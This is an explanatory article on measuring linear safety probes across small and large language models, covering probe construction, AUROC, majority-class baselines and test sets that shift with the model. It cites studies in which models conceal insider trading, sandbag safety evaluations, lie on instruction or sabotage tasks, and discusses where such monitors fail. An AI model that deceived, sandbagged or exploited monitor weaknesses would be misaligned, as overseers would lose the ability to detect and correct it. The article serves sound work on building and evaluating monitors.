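# Comparing safety probes across small and large language models: real detection and baseline artefacts

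## What a probe score says, and the argument from a higher score

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model and predicts a label from it, such as whether the model is lying, whether a user's request is harmful, or whether the model is in a test rather than in real use. Probes take little compute, because the language model already computes its internal state to produce text and the probe adds only one small calculation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of comparable performance.

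Researchers now fit such probes to models of many sizes and compare the scores. When the larger model's probe scores higher, they tend to conclude either that the larger model is easier to monitor or that it represents the property more clearly internally, but the two scores alone don't establish either conclusion.

### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. The length of this vector is the model's width. Larger models are usually wider and have more layers. Kumar (2026) studied four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The model with 1 billion parameters has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, and the one with 27 billion has 62 layers and a width of 5,376.

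To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, say "deceptive" and "honest", and runs them through the model under examination, the subject model. She saves the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens of the response, which leaves one vector *h* per text. Then she fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes out high for deceptive texts and low for honest ones. The usual method is logistic regression, which treats 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) as the probability that the text is deceptive and adjusts *w* and *b* until those probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies. Because the formula is linear, scoring each token and averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average. For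 the test, she freezes *w* and *b* and scores texts that played no part in the fitting.

The subject model stays fixed throughout. Each model needs its own probe because the coordinates of one model's activations do not correspond to those of another's. Comparing two models therefore always involves comparing two probes as well.

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) used this procedure to train a probe on simple statements of fact. The model was Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues reuse the recipe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and describe it in detail. The researchers feed each statement to the model twice, as if the model had written it, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "a deceptive" in place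 of "an honest". They discard the last five tokens, so the remaining text ends at something like "The blue whale is the", before any word that would make the statement true or false. Since the words of the response are the same both times, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the instruction. Strictly speaking, the probe learns to predict which instruction the model received.

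In the much richer test material, Llama concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging), or played a character with an incentive to lie. The researchers hoped that a direction found on trivial facts would carry over to these cases.

### What the scores measure

A probe outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. In an example test set of ten responses, the four deceptive ones score 9, 7, 6 and 2, and the six honest ones score 8, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5.5, four responses set off the alarm, and one of them is honest.

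| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are positive (here, deceptive) | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| True positive rate | Share of positive items that set off the alarm | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of negative items that set off the alarm | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items on the correct side of the threshold | 8 of 10, or 80% |
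| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate | (75% + 83%) / 2, or 79% |
| AUROC | Share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive item scores higher | 18 of 24, or 0.75 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. In the example, the deceptive response with score 9 outranks all six honest ones, those with 7 and 6 outrank five each, and the one with 2 outranks two. That is 18 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

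Accuracy depends on prevalence. In the example, a rule that calls every response honest would be right 60% of the time. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence and needs no threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for outright falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, this probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues likewise had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data but found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore miss most positive cases when few false alarms are allowed, and a comparison of two models can come out differently on AUROC than on the share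 of cases caught.

Apollo's probe had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. An AUROC of 0.96 means that a random deceptive response outscores a random honest one 96 times in 100. Apollo also reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected the true positive rate to 73.2% on the roleplaying set.

Apollo Research was fairly cautious about what the probe had found. It fired much less on ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, which suggested that it might partly be detecting deception-related text. It also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, did about as well, although Apollo had put more work into the probes than into this baseline. Apollo's other probes behaved differently on the same Llama model, so these differences came from the probes. One that read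 the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly, while one trained on roleplaying scenarios did not separate them.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings on a single model, Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. A probe's score depends on the combination of model, training texts, fitting procedure and test set.

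What a score shows also depends on what the label means. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model in a fictional scenario may be following an instruction to play a liar, without aiming to cause a false belief in anyone, and that it is unclear whether this should be labelled "deceptive". In one of Kumar's datasets, the model had answered correctly in 29–41% of the examples labelled "deceptive", despite the instruction to lie. His probes scored these examples just as well as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more on both. Kumar notes that this is consistent with the probes detecting an internal intention to deceive, but it is equally consistent with their recognising which kind of prompt the model was given.

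### Two claims from one number

Suppose the probe on model A has an AUROC of 0.95 and the probe on model B has 0.85. People draw two conclusions from this. The monitor claim is that a monitor on model A works better than one on model B. The representation claim is that model A represents the property more clearly than model B does.

The monitor claim is about a working device. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make it in *Telling FIBS*, where they report that their probes for detecting sabotage by AI agents improve as the underlying model grows. Wu and Wei (2026) turn it into a planning tool in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, where they fitted probes to 20 models from five families and measured the error, defined as 1 − AUROC. When the task was to tell true statements from false ones, the error of one type of probe fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters)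 to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion), or by about 14% with each doubling of size. A safety team could use this trend to decide how many labelled examples to collect before training a probe on a new model.

The representation claim is about the inside of the model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) makes this claim from probe scores. The study fitted probes to 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to separate test prompts from ordinary use. AUROC rose with size, and the paper concludes that larger models are more aware of being evaluated. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to scores that fall with size. The best AUROC in the Gemma 2 family drops from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion, and the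 paper calls the larger Gemma models less evaluation-aware by this metric.

Researchers often use a single set of scores to support both claims. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Balanced accuracy rose with the models' general capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. They treat this as a result about detectors and, more tentatively, as some evidence that internal representations of honesty become more accessible in more capable models. Wu and Wei also describe what they measure as how readable a behaviour is in a model's activations.

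But the monitor claim can be true without the representation claim being true. A large model told to lie might write blunt falsehoods, while a small one produces muddled half-truths. The probe on the large model will probably score higher, and if both models lie in these same ways in deployment, the monitor claim is correct. But the higher score doesn't show which model represents lying more clearly. Or the small model might represent lying perfectly well at a layer that nobody probed. The monitor on the large model would still be the better of the two that exist, but the representation claim would be false.

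### Six premises

To get from "0.95 against 0.85" to a conclusion about the two models, the argument needs some or all of the following.

1. **Each score beats guessing on its own test set.** An accuracy of 80% is a poor result where 85% of the items belong to one class. Two accuracies from sets with different prevalence are not on the same scale.
2. **The two test sets pose the same problem.** The items must be equally hard and the labels must mean the same thing. This is not automatic when each subject model writes its own test responses.
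3. **The answer cannot be read off the text.** If deceptive responses have telltale wording, a classifier that never sees an activation could find them too.
4. **Both probes had the same freedom to fit.** A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, so the wider model's probe has more weights to adjust, often on the same number of training examples.
5. **The researchers chose the layer, the direction of the score and the tokens in the same way for both models, and without the test data.** "Direction" here means which end of the scale counts as deceptive. A search through 62 layers has more chances of a lucky result than a search through 26.
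6. **Nothing relevant but size differs between the models.** Models of different sizes frequently come from different families, with different training data and different fine-tuning.

If any of these fails, the scores can show a gap between models that do not differ or hide a real difference, so equal scores are no safer to interpret than unequal ones.

The monitor claim needs the fewest premises. An operator who wants a reliable alarm needs the scores to beat guessing (1) and the tests to pose the same problem (2), and that problem must resemble the one in deployment. She also needs the part of premise 5 that keeps the test data out of the choices, because a layer picked for its result on the test set will not do as well on next month's traffic. She doesn't need premise 3, because a probe that catches lies by their wording still catches them, though a plain text classifier might then be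 enough. She doesn't need premise 4 either, because the extra width comes with the model and any improvement it brings on unseen texts is useful to her. Whether both probes were tuned equally carefully matters only if she wants to say something about the two models in general, since a monitor on A that beats one on B because of better tuning is still the better monitor.

The representation claim needs premises 1 to 5 in full. It attributes the higher score to a clearer representation inside the model, and each premise rules out a different explanation: a flattering baseline, an easier test, giveaway wording, a more flexible probe, or a luckier choice of layer. The same pair of scores can therefore support the monitor claim well and the representation claim hardly at all.

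Premise 6 differs from the others because neither claim needs it when the claim concerns only two named models. If a monitor on one particular Llama model works better than a monitor on one particular Gemma model, that is true whatever the cause. The premise becomes necessary when a claim about "model A" is extended to "larger models", as it is in nearly all of these papers. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* makes this generalization when it calls model capacity "a key driver" of the rise in scores.

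## Accuracy and the majority-class baseline

Differences in class balance can make a small model look easier to monitor than a large one. Suppose a probe on the small model classifies 91% of its test items correctly and a probe on the large model classifies 80% correctly, but 90% of the small model's test items are deceptive, compared with 50% of the large model's. A rule that ignores the activations and always answers "deceptive" would score 90% on the small model's test set and 50% on the large model's. The small model's probe improves on that rule by 1 percentage point, and the large model's probe by 30.

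The accuracy of always giving the more common answer is the majority-class baseline. If *p* is the prevalence, the baseline is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Two quantities follow from it:

gain = accuracy − baseline

normalised gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The normalised gain is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes. On the small model's test set, the baseline makes 10 errors per 100 items and the probe makes 9, so the normalised gain is 0.10. On the large model's set, the baseline makes 50 errors and the probe makes 20, so it is 0.60. Dividing by the baseline's errors matters because the test set limits how much accuracy a probe can gain. Even a perfect probe gains only 10 points over a 90% baseline.

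This reversal happens with real models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 factual questions. One of his probes uses the activations just before the first word of the answer to predict whether the model will decline to answer or answer incorrectly.

| Subject model | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
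|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 91.9% | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 73.2% | 16.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 53.6% | 30.3 | 0.65 |

Llama, the largest of the three models, has the highest probe accuracy but the smallest raw and normalised gains over the baseline. The baselines differ because the models decline at different rates. On questions about events after the training data that the model failed to answer correctly, Llama declined 97.5% of the time and Qwen 37.4%. The raw gains exaggerate the difference between Gemma and Llama. Gemma's raw gain is almost eight times Llama's, but Llama's probe could have gained at most 8.1 points and gained nearly half of that. The normalised gains are 0.65 for Gemma and 0.48 for Llama, which is much weaker evidence than the raw gains that Gemma's refusals are easier to predict.

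### One detector on five test sets

Accuracy depends on prevalence in a simple way:

accuracy = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × true negative rate

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe accuracy as a prevalence-weighted mean of the two rates. The table below applies the same detector, which catches 60% of deceptive responses and correctly passes 95% of honest ones, to two invented test sets and to the class counts of the three datasets that Apollo Research released. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

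| Test set | Deceptive / honest | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain (points) | Normalised gain | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% / 50% | 77.5% | 50.0% | 27.5 | 0.55 | 92% |
| One in ten deceptive | 10% / 90% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 0.15 | 57% |
| Apollo, insider trading | 91 / 80 | 76.4% | 53.2% | 23.2 | 0.50 | 93% |
| Apollo, sandbagging | 420 / 512 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 24.3 | 0.54 | 91% |
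| Apollo, roleplaying | 203 / 84 | 70.2% | 70.7% | −0.5 | −0.02 | 97% |

If a researcher tested one model on the balanced set and another on the set with one deceptive item in ten, she could find a 14-point difference in accuracy between two identical detectors. Their gains over the baseline would differ by 26 points in the opposite direction. Subtracting the baseline therefore shows when a detector does no better than always guessing the majority class, but it doesn't make results from different test sets comparable, and neither does the normalised gain.

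The roleplaying row looks odd, since 97% of the alarms are correct and the detector still fails to beat a constant answer. A little algebra explains it. When positives are the minority, the baseline is 1 − *p*, and the gain simplifies to

gain = *p* × true positive rate − (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

When negatives are the majority, a detector's accuracy minus the majority-class baseline equals the number of correct alarms minus the number of false alarms, as a share of all items. The detector therefore beats the baseline exactly when more than half of its alarms are correct. When positives are the majority, as in the roleplaying set, the same condition applies to its "honest" labels. In that set, the detector labels about 80 honest dialogues and 81 deceptive ones as honest, so slightly fewer than half of those labels are correct.

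Apollo's main results on these datasets are AUROCs, which don't depend on class balance. Accuracies computed on the same data need to be compared with the majority-class baseline, because 70% is no better than that baseline on roleplaying but well above it on insider trading.

Research on human lies has the same problem. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 classifiers for detecting lies in text. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% on balanced data, 77% where the majority class makes up 60% of the statements and 83.6% where it makes up 90%. Between the first case and the last, accuracy rises by nine points, but the gain over always guessing the majority class falls from 24 points to minus 6. Readers who compared two of these studies by accuracy alone would therefore tend to prefer the one with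 the less balanced data.

### Scores near or below the baseline

A detector can be useful even when its accuracy is below the majority-class baseline. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of these and correctly passes 90% of the honest ones. Its accuracy is 89.5%, against 95% for a rule that calls every response honest. But the detector flags 135 responses, and someone who reads only those will find 40 of the 50 deceptive ones, while the rule finds none. The detector's balanced accuracy is 0.85, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

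*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) takes the stricter view that any model scoring below its test set's majority-class baseline of 0.549 is less useful, in expectation, than always predicting the majority class. That is correct if both kinds of error are equally bad. In the example, the detector avoids 40 misses but adds 95 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which will often be true for a safety monitor. Low accuracy is therefore also poor evidence about the representation. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision to intervene in a conversation or stay silent, uses AUROC as its main measure because accuracy can understate what the activations contain when one class is rare.

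A score slightly above the baseline may be luck. Suppose a probe classifies 38 of 50 items correctly, or 76%, where the baseline is 70%. The 6-point gain is only three items. The standard error of an accuracy of 70% on 50 items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points, so the gain is less than one standard error. A probe with a long-run accuracy of 70% would get 38 or more right about 22% of the time. If researchers test two models on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 9 points.

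Adding test items reduces the uncertainty in accuracy slowly. With the 253 items in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, the 95% interval for a single accuracy still extends about 6 percentage points on either side. When both models are tested on the same items, the precision of the comparison depends on how many items they disagree on, so researchers can often detect smaller differences than they could with separate test sets.

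Accuracy is also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. With *k* equally common classes, the baseline is 1/*k*, so an accuracy of 60% is a gain of 10 points on a two-class task and 43 points on a six-class task. The normalised gains are 0.20 and 0.52. The higher figure does not establish that the model tested on six classes represents its property more clearly, because normalised gain also depends on how easy the classes are to tell apart. Some of the six may be trivially easy to distinguish, or two may be nearly synonymous. It is safer to merge classes until both models are tested on the same question. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) sorted language models' calls to external software tools into seven categories, six of them types of error. For their main comparison, they merged these into "correct" and "incorrect".

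### Measures that allow for guessing

Several measures include a comparison with guessing in the score itself. In the table, TP and FN count the positive items that the detector catches and misses, while FP and TN count the negative items that it wrongly flags and correctly passes. The last three columns show results for the earlier detector, with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a true negative rate of 0.95, at three prevalences. The rows for AUROC and precision–recall area treat its verdict as a two-valued score, so at each prevalence the two rates fully determine both areas.

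| Measure | Formula | Value under guessing | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised gain | (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) | 0 or below | 0.55 | 0.15 | −4.35 |
| Balanced accuracy | (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − *e*) / (1 − *e*), with *e* the agreement expected by chance | 0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
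| Matthews coefficient | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TN+FN)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | Probability that a positive item outscores a negative one, ties counting half | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Precision–recall area | Area under the curve of precision against true positive rate | *p* | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a detector would have if both classes were the same size. If a paper reports the detector's accuracy on each class, a reader can compute it by averaging the two. Kazei's probe on Qwen3-1.7B caught 122 of 147 refusals and correctly classified 369 of 402 wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 0.874, slightly below its plain accuracy of 0.894.

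Cohen's kappa has the same form as the normalised gain, but its baseline, *e*, is the accuracy of a rule that raises as many alarms as the detector and places them at random. At a prevalence of 0.1, the example detector raises an alarm on 10.5% of items. A random rule with that many alarms would be right 81.6% of the time, well below the 90% of the constant rule, so kappa stays at 0.54 while the normalised gain falls to 0.15. The detector with an accuracy of 89.5% against a baseline of 95% has a kappa of 0.39 because it does find lies.

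The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and labels, both coded as 0 or 1. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) shows how it depends on prevalence by writing its absolute value as the geometric mean of informedness and markedness. Informedness is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1, and it stays the same at any prevalence. Markedness is the share of alarms that are correct plus the share of "honest" verdicts that are correct, minus 1, and it falls as positives become rare. The coefficient is undefined for a rule that always gives the same verdict, because the denominator is then zero. Both the coefficient and kappa extend to more than two classes, sometimes with unexpected results. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) constructs an example in which additional errors raise the Matthews coefficient from 0 to 0.07.

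Of the six measures, only balanced accuracy and AUROC have the same value in all three columns, so they are the natural choices when two models' test sets have different prevalence, with two reservations.

The class balance of the training set can still affect balanced accuracy, because it can change the true positive and true negative rates at a given alarm threshold. In the simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), balanced accuracy is highest when the classes are about equal in size and falls as they become lopsided. This can happen in logistic regression because the constant *b* depends on the class balance of the training set. In the ideal case, going from 50% to 10% positives lowers *b* by ln 9, or about 2.2, and leaves the weights *w* unchanged. Every score drops by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. But fewer items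 now reach a probability of one half, so the true positive rate falls, and balanced accuracy at that threshold usually falls with it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, avoid this by giving both classes equal total weight when they fit their linear probes.

The other reservation is that the sampling error of balanced accuracy still depends on prevalence, because the smaller class has fewer items from which to estimate its rate. For a detector with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a true-negative rate of 0.90, the standard error of balanced accuracy is 2.5 points on 100 positive and 100 negative items, and 6.4 points on 10 positive and 190 negative items. The expected score is the same on both sets, but a ten-point difference between two models on the imbalanced set could easily be noise.

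### The dispute over precision–recall area

Many researchers think AUROC makes a detector look better than it is when positives are rare, and that the area under the precision–recall curve is a better measure. For example, with 10 lies among 10,000 honest responses, a false positive rate of 1% means 100 false alarms. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially deceptive for this reason. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for applications where only a small share of alarms can be false.

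Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for precision–recall plots in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on balanced and imbalanced data. At the threshold where one classifier found half of the positives, 75% of its alarms were correct on the balanced data, but only 25% were on the imbalanced data. This drop is visible in the precision–recall plot but not in the ROC plot.

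McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the conclusion that people draw from such results. They prove that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − *p*) × E[FPR(*t*) / *A*(*t*)]

Here *t* is the score of a random positive item, E is the average over such items, FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate at threshold *t*, and *A*(*t*) is the share of all items that score above *t*. For a given test set, the only difference that depends on the detector is the division by *A*(*t*). This division gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where *A*(*t*) is small.

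For example, among the ten responses from the previous section, the deceptive ones scored 9, 7, 6 and 2, the honest ones scored 8, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the AUROC was 0.75. Correcting the mistake at the top by swapping the honest 8 with the deceptive 7 raises the AUROC to 0.79. Correcting the one at the bottom by swapping the honest 3 with the deceptive 2 also raises it to 0.79. The precision–recall area, calculated as the average of the precision at each deceptive response, rises from 0.73 to 0.81 after the swap at the top, but only to 0.75 after the swap at the bottom. The two measures differ in how much weight they give these corrections even though the classes are not very unequal in size, with four deceptive responses out of ten.

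McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between precision–recall area and AUROC should depend on how people will use the detector. They recommend precision–recall area where false alarms are expensive and only the top of the ranking matters, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC where misses do serious harm, or where nobody yet knows how the detector will be used. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim precision–recall area is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only works that don't make it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* also defends AUROC, on the grounds that guessing scores 0.5 whatever the class balance.

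This last point seems decisive when comparing two models. If 10% of one model's test items are positive and 30% of the other's, guessing gives precision–recall areas of 0.10 and 0.30. Yeats and colleagues probed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for incorrect tool calls. Each model made its own mistakes, so the share of incorrect calls varied from 9% to 16%. They tried to correct for this by dividing each precision–recall area by the model's error rate. On this scale guessing always scores 1, but the maximum is 1 divided by the error rate, so a perfect probe would score 11.4 on the most accurate model and 6.1 on the least accurate ones. The maximum averages about 9 for the models with 70 billion parameters and about 7 for those with around 8 billion. The larger models' advantage of about 2 on this scale could therefore come largely from their lower error rates. Lower error rates could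 not explain their advantage of about 0.06 in AUROC, which is better evidence that errors are easier to detect in the larger models.

An operator who reads a probe's alarms needs to know what fraction of them will be false. Precision on a test set gives this fraction only if lies are as common in deployment as in the test set. Otherwise, the operator can calculate it from the probe's true and false positive rates at the chosen threshold and an estimate of how common lies are in deployment.

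### Why AUROC still depends on the items

AUROC compares the distribution of scores for positive items with the distribution for negative items. Prevalence affects only how many items come from each distribution, but using different items changes the distributions themselves.

Suppose someone adds six honest answers to questions about the weather to the ten responses above, and the probe scores them all below 0. Each of the four deceptive responses outranks all six, which adds 24 correct pairs. The AUROC rises from 18 of 24 to 42 of 48, or from 0.75 to 0.875, although the probe is no better at telling lies from the difficult honest responses. The AUROC rises because the new responses are easier to tell from lies. Prevalence also falls, from 40% to 25%, but six more honest responses as difficult as the first six would have lowered it equally and left the AUROC at about 0.75. In general, the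 AUROC on a mixed set of negatives is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the negatives.

Differences of this size occur in practice. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Apollo's roleplaying data and tested it on other deception tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on one version of the insider-trading task, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging, with the same model, layer and training data each time. If the 0.874 had come from a large model and the 0.606 from a small one, many readers would have attributed the gap to model size.

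The remedy is to test both models on the same items, which also equalises prevalence. McKenzie and colleagues did this with their probes for high-stakes requests and report mean AUROCs of 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B on the same six evaluation datasets. Neither class balance nor easier test items can explain the 0.029 difference between the smallest and largest models.

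Equal class balance alone would not have supported that conclusion. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested spam probes on Qwen3 models of several sizes and gave every test set equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that imbalance could not distort the scores. They found that larger models often needed fewer positive training examples. But they also removed the emails that the subject model misjudged when asked whether they were spam. A larger model will probably misjudge different emails from a smaller one, so two test sets that are both half spam can still differ in difficulty.

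## Test sets that change with the model

Researchers who apply one protocol to two models usually get two different test sets. The questions and instructions are the same, but the labels often depend on how each model responded. A filter may then remove different responses for each model, and the remaining responses differ in length and quality. Any of these differences can produce a gap between the two probe scores, even if the property being probed is equally easy to detect in both models' activations.

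### Labels that record behaviour

Suppose a small and a large model each have a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is wrong. Both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the small one gets 60% wrong while the large one gets 10% wrong. The two probes are equally good, each catching 80% of its model's wrong answers and passing 80% of the right ones.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
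| Wrong answers | 600 | 100 |
| Majority-class baseline | 60% | 90% |
| Probe accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Gain (points) | 20 | −10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 86% | 31% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the second-to-last row) and the true positive rate. It almost halves here, although the probe has not changed. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) may contain a real example of this. The F1 of one of its detectors fell steadily as the models grew, from 0.71 on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.34. The larger models hallucinated less, and the paper lists the resulting class imbalance as a possible cause, along with the larger number of classifier parameters and the small dataset of 817 samples.

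Class balance doesn't affect AUROC, so Yeats and colleagues call it a reliable metric for comparing models whose error rates differ. But models with different error rates also get different sets of questions wrong. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 questions are easy and both models answer them correctly, 500 are of medium difficulty and only the large model answers them correctly, and 100 are hard and both models get them wrong. Suppose also that both probes track only difficulty, and that any given question gets the same score from both. A hard question scores higher than an easy one in 95% of pairs, a medium one scores higher than an easy one in 90%, and a hard one scores higher than a medium one in 65%.

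For the small model, the medium and hard questions are the positives, so the AUROC is (500 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.95) / 600, or 0.91. For the large model, only the hard questions are positives and the medium ones are negatives, so the AUROC is (400 × 0.95 + 500 × 0.65) / 900, or 0.78. The two probes' scores are identical on every question. The large model's probe does worse because it has to separate hard questions from medium ones, which the small model's probe did not have to do. With other numbers, the large model's probe could have the higher AUROC.

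At the other extreme, very weak models give too few correct answers to estimate AUROC precisely. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models answered 200 trivia questions without access to documents, and one got 12 right and the other 5. With five correct answers, each one determines a fifth of the AUROC. The 95% intervals for the hallucination detectors in that study were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, larger than most of the differences between models that people want to interpret.

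Lie detection has a further complication, because a test set contains lies only if the model complies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models in 12 settings meant to induce lies. Qwen3-235B lied less often than the smaller Qwen3-80B (20.1% of cases against 23.8%), but GPT-OSS-120B lied more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (41.7% against 25.6%). Without balancing, the majority-class baselines would therefore be about 80% for Qwen3-235B and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B.

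Hopkins and colleagues avoided this by evaluating on equal numbers of lies and truthful responses. Balancing doesn't keep the mix of lie types the same across models, though. In their setting for unfaithful explanations, where a model justifies an answer without mentioning the hint that led to it, the lie rate rose from 51% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 27 billion, while in some other settings it fell. If a researcher pools all lies and then balances the classes, unfaithful explanations will make up a larger share of the larger model's lies.

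The labels can also be wrong more often for one model than for another. Hopkins and colleagues at first inferred some labels from behaviour, for example by counting a changed answer as sycophancy when the user had hinted at an opinion. After a GPT-5 judge reviewed the cases, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the supposed lies were probably random variation in the model's answers. Under the original rule, a model with unstable answers would get more false "lie" labels than a model with stable ones.

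Kumar gave all four Gemma 3 models the same 1,000 factual questions with an instruction to answer falsely, and counted a lie as verified if the response did not contain the correct answer. The verified share was 71.2% at 1 billion parameters, 59.2% at 4 billion, 65.7% at 12 billion and 61.6% at 27 billion. These figures don't show that the smallest model followed the instruction most often, because a model that doesn't know an answer will seldom include it by accident, and its response will then be counted as a lie. The check also depends on exact wording. When the 4B model replied that the musical *South Pacific* takes place during World War II, the reply passed as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII".

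### What filters leave behind

Researchers often drop responses that don't fit their definition. Kumar kept the unverified lies to avoid selection bias, but he planned a sandbagging dataset limited to questions that the model answered correctly when told to be honest and incorrectly when told to underperform. Out of up to 2,000 questions, one qualified for each of the two smaller models and none for the two larger ones, so he had no sandbagging test at any model size.

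Less drastic filters leave enough data for a test, but the test differs for each model. The lie-detection case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) covers four open-weight models, with roughly 5,000 transcripts each. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly, so the statements that qualify depend on what each model knows. The study then tests how the probes generalise to three other kinds of lie. Two involve harmful requests, such as denying knowledge to a user who has stated a harmful purpose, and the third is claiming the opposite of an earlier self-description. Llama has data for all three kinds, Gemma only for the third, and Mistral and Qwen only for the first two. Gemma and Mistral have no kind in common, so a difference between their average scores on unfamiliar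 lies could be due entirely to the kinds of lie tested.

Filtering for known answers makes sense because a model that doesn't know the truth can't lie about it. Cooney and colleagues likewise keep only questions that each model answers correctly. But this filter will leave fewer hard questions in a small model's set.

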